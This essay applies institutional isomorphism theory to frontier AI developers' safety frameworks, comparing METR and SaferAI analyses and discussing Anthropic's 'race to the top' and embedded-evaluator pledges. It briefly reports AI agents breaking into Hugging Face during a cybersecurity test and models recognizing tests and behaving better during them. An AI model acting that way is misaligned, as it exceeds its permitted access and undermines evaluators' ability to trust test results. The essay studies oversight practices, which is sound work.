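# Institutional isomorphism and the convergence of AI developers' safety practices

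## What the theory says and where it came from

Institutional isomorphism is the process by which organizations in one field become alike through pressure to appear legitimate rather than through gains in efficiency. The standard statement of this idea from organizational sociology is *The Iron Cage Revisited*, by DiMaggio and Powell (1983), two young sociologists at Yale. They argued that organizations become alike because they copy one another, answer to the same authorities and hire from the same professions, whether or not this improves anything. According to Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, the article became the most cited in the history of the *American Sociological Review*.

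Researchers have since applied the idea to schools, hospitals, city governments and large corporations, but few have applied it to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Several of these companies publish safety policies with a good deal in common. That similarity is weak evidence that the policies are sound if the companies adopted them mainly because others had.

DiMaggio and Powell came to their question through case studies. Powell had studied American book publishing as it passed from family firms to corporations. DiMaggio had traced how New England's nineteenth-century performance venues, which once offered both minstrel shows and readings from Shakespeare, split into popular and elite houses. The "iron cage" of their title is associated with Max Weber, who thought that bureaucracy, once established, would be almost impossible to undo, and who attributed its spread mainly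 to market competition. DiMaggio and Powell agreed that bureaucracy had spread, but thought that by the late twentieth century the state and the professions had come to do more than the market to make organizations alike.

### Formal structure and legitimacy

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) had laid part of the groundwork six years earlier by distinguishing an organization's formal structure (its offices, programs and written policies) from the work its people do day to day. Field researchers kept finding broken rules, decisions that nobody put into effect, and inspection so vague that it controlled very little. Organizations are usually thought to adopt formal structure because it coordinates work well, but if it often fails to do so, its popularity needs another explanation.

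Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations set up offices and policies partly to gain legitimacy, the general belief that an organization is run as it should be. Every modern society has accepted ideas about the proper means to a given end. Meyer and Rowan called these ideas rationalized myths because people assume they are sound without checking the results, though the ideas may still be true. Having the expected offices and policies helps an organization justify its conduct and avoid awkward questions, and lacking them makes it look negligent. Even if nobody reads or believes the analyses of a company's economists, the analyses reassure investors, and managers can cite them as proof of prudence if the plan fails. Similarly, companies need safety rules and safety departments to avoid a charge of negligence, and a No Smoking sign serves that purpose whether or not anyone enforces it.

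How far this holds depends on the kind of work. When customers can easily judge a product, they inspect it, and efficiency tends to decide which firms survive. The survival of schools, research units and other organizations whose output is hard for outsiders to appraise depends more on outsiders' confidence in them. Meyer and Rowan took no position on the overall effect of ceremony, but they thought public commitment to a structure might draw better efforts out of the people who work under it.

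DiMaggio and Powell built on this by dividing isomorphism into two types. Competitive isomorphism occurs under free and open competition, where badly designed firms fail or learn, and the survivors look alike because the same design suits the same conditions. Institutional isomorphism arises because organizations also compete for political power and legitimacy. Both can affect the same practice at different times. They illustrate this with Lynne Zucker and Pamela Tolbert's research on civil service reform in American cities. Early on, cities adopted the reform to solve a problem, and a city's size, its immigrant population and the strength of its reform movement largely predicted whether it would do so. Later these characteristics no longer predicted adoption, because people had come to see the reform as part of a proper city government, and cities adopted it to protect their reputations.

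DiMaggio and Powell allow that managers may pursue efficiency in good faith. They are interested in the range of options that managers consider sensible in the first place, and in how that range narrows as a field matures.

### The field and the three pressures

DiMaggio and Powell define an organizational field as the organizations that together make up a recognizable area of institutional life: key suppliers, customers, regulators and the producers of similar goods or services. Two companies can share a field without dealing with each other if they stand in similar relations to the same third parties. Researchers have to find a field's boundary by observation because they can't draw it in advance. Four signs show that a field is forming: its organizations interact more, clear patterns of dominance and alliance appear among them, each has to deal with more information about the others, and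 the participants become aware that they are engaged in a common enterprise.

Within a field, similarity can come from what DiMaggio and Powell called coercive, mimetic and normative pressure.

Coercive pressure consists of demands from those an organization depends on, such as the state, funders or large customers. These demands need not be legally binding. In the 1930s, for example, the United Charities, a funding body, changed the structures, methods and philosophies of the social service agencies that relied on its support, and the agencies became more alike.

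Mimetic pressure pushes organizations to copy others when nobody knows what works. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Japan's imperial government sent officials abroad to study Western institutions that seemed successful: the courts, army and police in France, the navy and postal system in Britain, and banking and art education in the United States. The organization being copied may not know it. Organizational models also spread through staff who change jobs and consulting firms that sell the same few designs to many clients.

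Normative pressure comes from the standards that staff bring from shared training, careers and professional networks. James C. March and James G. March studied school superintendents in Wisconsin and found them so alike in background and outlook that further advancement seemed to be a matter of chance. People who were schooled and selected in the same way tend to see the same problems and choose the same remedies.

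Most actual cases involve more than one pressure. The 1983 article describes a large public television station that reorganized on the advice of consultants. Its managers doubted that the new structure was more efficient, and some departments ended up duplicating one another's work, but the managers expected the station's corporate sponsors to see the change as a sign of business sense. The station was New York's WNET, and Harrison adds that it was also facing deep cuts in government funds. The case involves copying, dependence on funders, and advisers with a standard product. DiMaggio and Powell warned from the beginning that researchers might not always be able to tell the three pressures apart in practice, and later attempts to measure them have confirmed this.

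### The hypotheses

The article then sets out twelve hypotheses about when organizations will become alike, six about single organizations and six about whole fields. DiMaggio and Powell did not test any of them in the article, and they stated each one on the assumption that other things are equal.

Four of the theory's predictions concern dependence. The more an organization depends on another, the more it will come to resemble it in structure, internal climate and focus. The more concentrated its supply of money, staff or other resources, the more it will change to resemble the organizations that provide them. Organizations in a field will be more alike where one source of support (or several similar ones) provides their vital resources, and also where they deal heavily with state agencies. Bargaining power explains most of this, because an organization that can get its resources elsewhere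 can refuse a demand.

DiMaggio and Powell expected uncertainty to lead to rapid convergence after a short period of experiment, though one might expect organizations that do not know what works to try many different things. They proposed that the less certain the relation between means and ends, the more an organization will model itself on others that it considers successful. Ambiguous goals have the same effect, because outsiders who cannot judge an organization by its results judge it by its appearance, and insiders who disagree about its purpose find it easier to copy another organization than to reopen the dispute. Across a field, convergence is faster when technology is uncertain, goals are ambiguous, and there are few visible alternatives to copy. Newcomers might have brought in variety, but they imitate established practice to make up for having no record of their own.

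The remaining hypotheses deal with professions and ties between organizations. The more an organization relies on academic credentials to choose staff, and the more its managers take part in trade and professional associations, the more it will resemble its peers. A field will be more uniform if it is more professionalized, or if its structure is more settled, meaning that everyone agrees which organizations are at the center and which are at the edge.

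Testing these claims requires a measure of similarity. DiMaggio and Powell suggested choosing some features of the organizations and checking statistically whether the variation around the average shrinks. They didn't specify which features to use, and they noted that organizations can be similar on one dimension and far apart on another. The choice of features can therefore determine whether a study finds convergence. For example, nearly all companies may have a written policy but differ widely in what their policies require.

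Powell (2023) restated the argument and made its limits explicit in a lecture that shares the article's title, *The Iron Cage Revisited*. He said that fierce competition that selects on performance is enough by itself to make organizations alike. The institutional account applies where such competition is absent, the field is well structured, and at least one further condition holds: the organizations face common regulation, cannot tell or predict what success is, or house professions with projects of their own. He also listed the objections he would raise if he reviewed the article today. Coercive pressure sounds much like the older idea of resource dependence, and the article doesn't explain how established practices die out or what happens when the pressures conflict. Not every organization gives way to these pressures. The textbook chapter *How Are Organizations Shaped by Broader Social-Political-Cultural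 Processes?* draws on work by Christine Oliver, who pointed out that organizations can also bargain over a demand, dodge it, defy it or try to change it.

### Diffusion and decoupling

Diffusion is the spread of a practice from one adopter to the next over time. It can make organizations more alike, but researchers have often confused it with similarity itself. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, found that many empirical studies had reversed the original argument and treated isomorphism as a cause of diffusion. Other studies showed that a practice had spread widely and assumed that its adopters had become similar. But adopters can use the same name for a practice while doing different things, and a practice that reaches only half of a field can make the two halves less alike. Similarity can also arise without diffusion, as when one law binds every firm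 on the same day.

Boxenbaum and Jonsson report that Rachel Ashworth, George Boyne and Rick Delbridge found a high degree of isomorphism in British public organizations when they measured compliance with institutional pressure, but a much lower degree when they measured convergence on a common practice. Matthew Kraatz and Edward Zajac found that American college programs became less alike as the field matured, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

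An organization can adopt a policy without carrying it out, which is called policy-practice decoupling. Later researchers distinguished this from means-ends decoupling, in which the organization carries out a policy that does not achieve its purpose. Meyer and Rowan were writing mainly about policy-practice decoupling. They argued that organizations that depend on legitimacy keep their structures separate from the actual work and try to minimize inspection, because close inspection would put the mismatch on record. But their remark that "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients" comes close to means-ends decoupling, because the hospital performs the accepted procedure and the procedure substitutes for the result.

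The founders of the theory disagreed on this point. DiMaggio and Powell expected real internal change to accompany the ceremonial kind, partly because organizations find it easier to work with one another when their internal practices match their outward appearance. They also cited research on how staff hired largely for show begin to argue for their own function, which can eventually shift power inside the organization. On this view, a company that sets up a safety team for appearances may end up giving it more influence than intended, whereas on the earlier view engineers will be able to work around the team. The theory does not settle which is more likely, so the answer has to come from evidence about particular companies.

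### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States, the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its subsidiary Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon also train their own large models. In China, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu build models that are nearly as capable. The field consists of these companies and their regulators, investors, chip makers, cloud providers, outside evaluators and large customers.

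Many of the developers have published a safety framework, a policy for finding, testing and limiting severe risks from their models. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A typical framework names a few kinds of severe harm, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, or AI systems that speed up their own development beyond human control. For each, it sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards, and describes how the developer will test whether a model is near that threshold. Most of the safeguards either protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run a copy) from theft or limit what users can get the model to do. Most frameworks also specify who inside the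 company decides and what the company will publish, and some specify when the company would hold back a model or stop developing it.

The hypotheses about uncertainty fit this field best. Nobody can yet show how much a given threshold or safeguard lowers the chance of a catastrophe, because the worst outcomes the frameworks are meant to prevent have not happened, so there is no failure rate to measure. The developers' goals are also ambiguous. OpenAI and Anthropic both say their purpose is to benefit humanity and both compete hard for customers, and people inside and outside the companies disagree about what "safe enough" would mean. Finally, when Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, a company that wanted something similar had hardly any other template to study. By DiMaggio and Powell's reasoning, developers in these conditions should quickly converge on whatever the most respected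 among them did first.

The effect of dependence is harder to judge. The developers share a small set of suppliers: Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and a few cloud companies own much of the computing capacity. This is the concentration of vital resources that the hypotheses describe. But even complete dependence on a chip maker that asks only for payment would do little to make developers' safety policies alike. Supporting the hypothesis would require evidence that suppliers also make demands about safety.

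Powell's condition about competition is the hardest to apply to AI developers, since few industries compete as fiercely on performance. Perhaps the condition holds for their safety practices but not for their products. Customers can compare models on price, speed and skill within days of a release, so competition may well explain why the products look alike. But customers can't readily judge whether a safety framework would prevent a disaster, and a company with a poor one can keep winning customers for years.

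## How similar developers' safety frameworks have become

The theory applies only to the extent that the frameworks are similar. How similar they are depends on what one compares: whether a company has a framework, which headings the framework contains, or what the company commits to under each heading.

### From one framework to twelve

The main dates are as follows.

- September 2023: Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had introduced the idea earlier that year.
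- December 2023: OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework.
- May 2024: Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework. In the same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish frameworks of their own.
- August 2024: METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) named only three signatories with detailed frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.
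- December 2024: DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw strong similarities to the international efforts.
- February 2025: The Seoul signatories' deadline arrived with the AI Action Summit in France.
- December 2025: An updated edition, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), listed twelve frameworks. The additions came from Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.
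- June 2026: The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine leading developers by a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, closed its collection of evidence. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had frameworks. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu (under its newer name, Z.ai) and the French company Mistral did not.

The index covers too few companies to replace METR's total.

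The Seoul commitments were voluntary. According to a UK government press release, each company would explain how it measures the risks of its most capable models, the threshold at which a severe risk would become intolerable without adequate safeguards, and what it would do to stay below that threshold. The companies promised that, in the most extreme circumstances, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. They would take advice on the thresholds from trusted parties, including their home governments "as appropriate", and publish the thresholds before the summit in France.

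By December 2025, well after the deadline, ten of the sixteen original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments had published a framework. Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had not, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI. Four more companies signed after the summit, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Of these, Magic and Nvidia published frameworks, but the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax did not.

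No Chinese developer is among the twelve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework. DeepSeek did sign China's domestic commitments, and more Chinese companies have signed these than have published frameworks. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers dismissed such pledges as "generic and used only as a reference" when the companies signing them have no framework. Companies without a framework may still do safety work, and the institute's reviewers gave Zhipu and Alibaba some credit for their dedicated safety teams. But studies that compare the twelve leave out every company that chose not to publish, so they make the field look more uniform than it is.

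### The headings they share

METR's comparison identifies nine common elements. In December 2025 their distribution across the twelve frameworks was as follows.

| Element | What the company writes down | Frameworks with it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | The level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards | 9 |
| Model weight security | How it will protect the weights from theft | 11 |
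| Deployment safeguards | How it will stop users from misusing dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it would hold back a model | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it would stop building one | 8 |
| Full elicitation | How its tests will avoid underestimating a model | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Who inside or outside the company will check that it follows the policy | 12 |
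| Updates | How it will revise the policy | 12 |

The counts total 89 of a possible 108, or 82 percent. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine elements, Amazon has eight and xAI has six. Most of the missing elements are in the frameworks of companies further from the frontier. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, has only four.

This agreement is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. First, METR chose its headings in 2024 by looking for what the first three frameworks had in common, so those three were bound to match, and the later nine are measured by how closely they resemble the first three. Second, the three elements that all twelve frameworks share are the least demanding. Almost any corporate policy names some safeguards, gives someone responsibility and allows for revision. The rarest element is full elicitation, which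 requires a company to work hard to find out what its own model can do.

The frameworks also largely agree on which dangers matter. In METR's summary, eleven of the twelve cover biological or chemical weapons in some form, and nearly all cover cyberattacks. Only six specifically mention AI that speeds up AI research, though METR counts this among the three most common concerns. Naver and xAI write more broadly about loss of control. Google DeepMind and Nvidia include manipulation, which most of the others leave out. Cohere concentrates on risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation and unlawful discrimination, which are closer to a business customer's everyday concerns than to catastrophes.

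The frameworks differ more in how they define thresholds, though the biological weapons thresholds that METR compared in December 2025 had a good deal in common. Anthropic's threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. One of the tests for Microsoft's "high" level was very similar, requiring meaningful help to someone with a similar education in developing and delivering a known weapon. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, set its threshold at help for a person with only introductory experience of biology.

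OpenAI compared the model's help with what people could do using the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compared it with what they could do without generative AI, which is nearly the same baseline. But OpenAI asked whether a novice could create a known biological or chemical threat, while Google DeepMind asked whether the help would add to expected harm "at severe scale". A model that helped novices make a weak chemical agent might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. All of these definitions also depend on words such as "meaningful", "significantly" and "severe", which each company interprets for itself.

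Companies also disagree about what evidence to use. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmark scores, unlike most other companies. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds to keep flexibility while the science of risk assessment is young.

### Complying with a demand and resembling one another

Research on public services has faced a similar problem. Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge's study of British public organizations measured both compliance, the extent to which each organization moves toward what an outside authority asks of it, and convergence, the extent to which the organizations become more similar to one another.

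Organizations can largely comply with a demand yet converge little, as they did in that study. If they all move the same distance toward the demand from different starting points, they have all complied, but the gaps between them are as wide as before. A demand may also be loose enough for organizations to satisfy it in different ways. In a hypothetical example, a government asks three companies to each publish a framework that includes at least two of four practices.

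| Practice | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for biological weapons | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside testing before release | Yes | No | No |
| An officer who can stop a release | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for halting training | No | Yes | No |

All three companies comply and have the same score, two out of four, but their practices differ. A and B have no practice in common, A and C share only the threshold, and B and C share only the officer.

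One way to detect the difference is to score an imaginary company that adopts every practice found at any of the three. Here it would score four out of four, twice as much as any real company. If B and C had copied A, each real company would still score two, but so would the imaginary one, because all three would have the same practices.

METR's counts include a real case of the same kind. Naver and Nvidia each have five of the nine elements, but they share only the three that every developer has. Naver also states conditions for holding back a model and says when it will run tests. Nvidia's other two elements are a section on protecting model weights and conditions for halting development.

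### What the companies commit themselves to

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in AI risk management, examined the content under the headings. They graded the same twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0 percent, if the framework did not mention it, to 100 percent for exemplary treatment. A definite commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and grouped them into four dimensions of equal weight.

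Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 percent and a median of 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get by adopting the best provision among the twelve companies on each criterion. It was 54 percent, three times the median.

The table gives these figures for each dimension, along with the highest score any one company achieved. Risk identification covers how a company finds and models dangers. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and how it turns that into thresholds. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

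| Dimension | Median | Best single company | Peer ceiling | Gap between median and ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% | 55 points |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% | 33 points |
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% | 31 points |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% | 22 points |

The gap between the ceiling and the best single company's score is a better guide to similarity than the low median, since twelve identical frameworks could all score 18 percent. The ceiling takes the highest of the twelve grades on each of 65 criteria. If the other companies had only weaker versions of the best company's provisions, the ceiling would equal that company's score of 34 percent. It is 20 points higher because different companies have the strongest provisions on different criteria. Only Anthropic documents a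 position like an executive risk officer. Meta has the most developed risk modeling and publishes concrete scenarios of how an attack might unfold. OpenAI divides the risks from autonomous AI into categories that it tracks separately, and Google DeepMind covers the widest range of dangers. Some of the 20 points may be an artifact, however, because taking the highest grades also picks up cases where the graders were a little generous.

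The frameworks are much more alike in what they omit. No company commits to a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and all twelve score 10 percent or less on that criterion. None publishes estimates of how likely or how severe its scenarios are. All score below 25 percent on defining how much risk they will tolerate.

Shared omissions are poor evidence of copying, because companies may leave out what nobody knows how to do. Stelling and colleagues suggest this explains why even the highest scores in risk analysis are low, since the methods may still be under development. The explanation is weaker for governance, where companies could borrow practices from older industries. Internal audit is standard in banks, for example, but seven of the twelve companies score zero on it.

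The researchers acknowledge the study's limits. They scored documents, so a company can do well while ignoring its own promises, or badly because it is careful but writes little. They checked whether a commitment was present, so a company could earn credit for a threshold set far too high. Two people might reasonably disagree about whether a passage deserves 25 or 50 percent, though several researchers reviewed each score and the team published its reasoning. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

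Rankings depend on these choices. Meta came out one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whose framework contains more discretionary wording. The Future of Life Institute put Google DeepMind ahead in 2026, using a panel of seven experts and much the same indicators for this part of its index. The documents also change quickly. Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and METR's *Published company policies* lists five later versions, beginning with 3.0 in February 2026. Several developers have weakened earlier commitments in some of their revisions.

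The most recent evidence, from the Future of Life Institute in June 2026, shows the same mixture. Its reviewers found that all five developers with frameworks still had few quantitative thresholds. The developers differed more in how they make decisions. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer and commits to outside reviews. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that its leadership can override. Meta gives its board no power over deployment decisions, and the reviewers found no defined decision-maker at xAI.

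None of this measures whether the contents have become more alike over time. DiMaggio and Powell's test is whether the variation around the average shrinks, which requires applying the same criteria at two or more dates. SaferAI's earlier assessment, from 2024, isn't comparable because it covered all of a company's public documents. Researchers can still show that safety frameworks, which one company had in September 2023, had become normal among large Western developers by the end of 2025, with much the same outline.

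Those developers' frameworks closely resemble one another in their headings and choice of main risks, less so in how they define thresholds, and only weakly in who can stop a release. One would expect this pattern if companies had copied an outline from the early leaders and filled it in themselves, or if they were responding to a common demand, such as the one they accepted in Seoul, that left most of the details to them.

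## Copying rivals when nobody knows what works

Companies can end up with the same outline by copying one another. DiMaggio and Powell called this mimetic pressure and attributed it to uncertainty. A company has a problem, such as how to stop people from misusing a new model, and no reliable way to tell which solution is best. Developing its own solution would take months, and nobody could confirm afterwards that it was right.

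When an AI developer doesn't know which safety practices work, its managers look for another company to copy, usually one in a similar situation whose judgment they respect. In most cases they adopt that company's published policy, because the staff, tests and habits behind it are harder to observe from outside.

Each time a company adopts a practice, the next company has one more example to cite, and companies without the practice stand out a little more. Outsiders also start to measure every company by it, as METR did when it took the headings for its comparison from the first three frameworks. Eventually a company may adopt the practice mainly because not having it would look odd, as happened with civil service reform in American cities.

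### Three ways to imitate

Haunschild and Miner (1997), in *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation*, studied how companies making acquisitions chose an investment bank to advise them. They distinguished three kinds of copying. Frequency imitation means doing what many others do. Trait imitation means doing what a certain type of organization does, such as large or prominent ones. Outcome imitation means doing what seems to have worked for others. They found that all three operated independently, but companies copied on the basis of outcomes only when those outcomes were very conspicuous. Uncertainty strengthened frequency imitation and had a less consistent effect on the other two.

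AI developers could not engage in frequency imitation at first, because only one company had a safety framework in September 2023. By 2025, a developer could see that most of its large Western rivals had a framework. Trait imitation was possible from the start, because everyone knew which developers led the field.

Outcome imitation is harder, because the catastrophes that the safeguards are meant to prevent have not happened, so developers can't tell from the record whom to copy. Some safeguards do have visible results. For example, a company can measure how often a filter blocks known tricks for extracting weapons advice, and rivals can copy a filter that scores well. Managers can also copy practices that earned a rival praise, customers or recruits, though that success may have nothing to do with safety.

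Failures are easier to see than successes. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a cybersecurity test. Until recently, outside evaluators had often tested only finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research (2026) argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that such tests could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates models itself and wants to do more of this work inside developers, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but several researchers had made the same point before the incident. The break-in gave developers a reason to stop relying on late tests alone, but they still did not know which replacement would work.

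### How sensible choices can add up to a mistake

Copying can be reasonable for each company and still lead most of them to the wrong choice. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed this with a simple model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

Firms decide one after another whether to adopt a practice, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each firm runs a private test that gives the right answer 70 percent of the time. The firm can see what earlier firms chose but not what their tests found. If the evidence for and against is evenly balanced, the firm tosses a coin.

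Suppose the practice is good. (If it is bad, the same arithmetic applies in reverse.) The first firm has only its own test, so it adopts the practice with probability 0.7. The second firm can infer the first firm's test result from its choice. It makes the same choice if its own test gave the same result, and otherwise tosses a coin, because the two results cancel out.

| What the first two firms do | Calculation | Probability |
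|---|---|---|
| Both adopt (right) | 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) | 59.5% |
| Both reject (wrong) | 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) | 19.5% |
| They disagree | 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 | 21% |

A third firm that has seen two adoptions will adopt even if its own test came out negative. Its result cancels the first firm's positive one, but the second firm's adoption remains. The second firm may have tossed a coin, but it is more likely to have had a positive result than a negative one. The third firm would also have adopted after a positive test, so the fourth firm learns nothing from its choice. That leaves the fourth firm in the same position as the third. The result is an information cascade, in which the fourth firm and every firm after it adopt regardless of their own test results.

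If the first two firms disagree, their results cancel and the third firm starts afresh. Eventually a pair will agree. The chance that they settle on the wrong choice is 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25 percent. For a test that is right with probability p, the chance is (1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

A firm that relied only on its own test would be wrong 30 percent of the time, so watching others helps only a little. If eleven firms shared their results and followed the majority, they would be wrong only about 8 percent of the time. The cascade wastes most of what the firms know because nobody else learns the later firms' results.

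Several of the model's assumptions don't hold for AI developers. A developer can run many tests, before and after it adopts a safeguard, and it can reverse its choice. All twelve frameworks that METR compared provide for revision. Developers also publish some of their test results and reasoning, so a follower can learn from more than a rival's decision to adopt a practice. A follower can also adopt only part of the practice or change it. Even in the original model, cascades are fragile. Everyone knows that the herd is relying on very little evidence, so a modest amount of new public information can reverse its behavior.

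How much this helps depends on whether a developer's tests can answer the question. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said it was very difficult to know whether results apply outside the test setting. Evaluators also worry that AI models increasingly recognize tests and behave better during them. If a test is right only 55 percent of the time, the formula gives a 43 percent chance of a wrong cascade. The cascade model also assumes that each firm's errors are independent. Developers that use similar methods, or hire the same few evaluators, are likely to make the same mistakes, so even pooling their results would help less than calculated.

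### The "race to the top"

Anthropic has tried to get rivals to copy its safety practices. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this strategy a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes it as setting an example and using "market-like forces" to bring the rest of the industry along. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and they may match its practices to avoid losing staff.

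Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When one of them accepts an offer, he asks, "please tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". After a few candidates have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in X. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

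A rival that responds in this way has learned what attracts engineers. Haunschild and Miner call this outcome imitation, with hiring as the outcome here, and it will spread whatever appeals to recruits. Their preferences may be a fair guide to safety, since many recruits are AI researchers who can judge a practice better than most customers can. But their reports can mislead. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice to show Anthropic that they fit its culture, which would give other companies an exaggerated idea of how much the practice matters, although he expects the effects to be good in most cases. Amodei doesn't identify the practices or the companies that responded, so outsiders can't check his account.

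Amodei says the strategy works best for a company in the lead, which "can pull others upward with more force", though he concedes that a company in second place can exert some of the same pull. This fits what Haunschild and Miner found about trait imitation. Amodei also acknowledges that a safety-minded company at the front speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate, so the company is encouraging its rivals to race toward superintelligence in exchange for safety standards that won't be enough. Amodei argues that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its example can make the overall risk lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. Nobody can observe the world without Anthropic, so the disagreement depends largely on how fast one thinks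 the other companies would have moved anyway.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, made a narrower objection in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, in April 2025. He accepted that competition brings some improvements, because customers complain when a model is unreliable, and once one company has a fix, its rivals hurry to find their own. But he argued that pressure to be safer does not get every developer to adopt safe enough practices, which he called the adoption problem. His example was Meta, which published its framework 17 months after Anthropic. He wanted minimum practices for everyone, to "lift up the floor". The argument is strongest for catastrophic risks, because a single careless developer might cause a disaster however careful the others are.

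Defenders of the race can answer that Meta and xAI did eventually publish frameworks, and that outsiders can hold a company to a public commitment. Anthropic's rivals can also apply pressure. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly criticized the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out dangerous abilities in AI research. These replies show that imitation does some good, but they don't solve the adoption problem, and Amodei doesn't claim that imitation can. His November essay proposes legislation, and Mowshowitz quotes his remark that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

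Another objection is that there may have been little imitation. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) points out that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks share structural features with Anthropic's, but that the companies may have developed them in parallel under similar regulatory pressure. A simpler possibility is that OpenAI, like Anthropic, took the idea from METR, which had introduced it before Anthropic published its policy. OpenAI's framework appeared three months after Anthropic's, which is long enough to copy an outline but also consistent with OpenAI having already started work.

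Dubach suggests comparing how quickly rivals adopt safety practices with how quickly they match advances in capability. He thought the evidence up to May 2026 showed capability spreading faster. This comparison helps judge whether safety is keeping up, but it can't establish who copied whom, because a law could make safety practices spread quickly and imitation could be slow. A better test of copying would be a case in which one company made a specific and unusual promise on a known date, and a rival responded to it by name.

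### The embedded-evaluator pledges

Such a case arose on September 12, 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to slow their progress and committed Anthropic to a first step without waiting for anyone else. Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators embedded in the company "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether it was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator and compared the arrangement to the way regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks.

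OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded the same day. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he called evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said that OpenAI would have them too.

Six days later Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the testing of models and their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic also agreed to pay Accenture while saying that pooled or government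 money would be better. Anthropic's reason was the "importance and urgency of this work" (quoted in CNBC, 2026).

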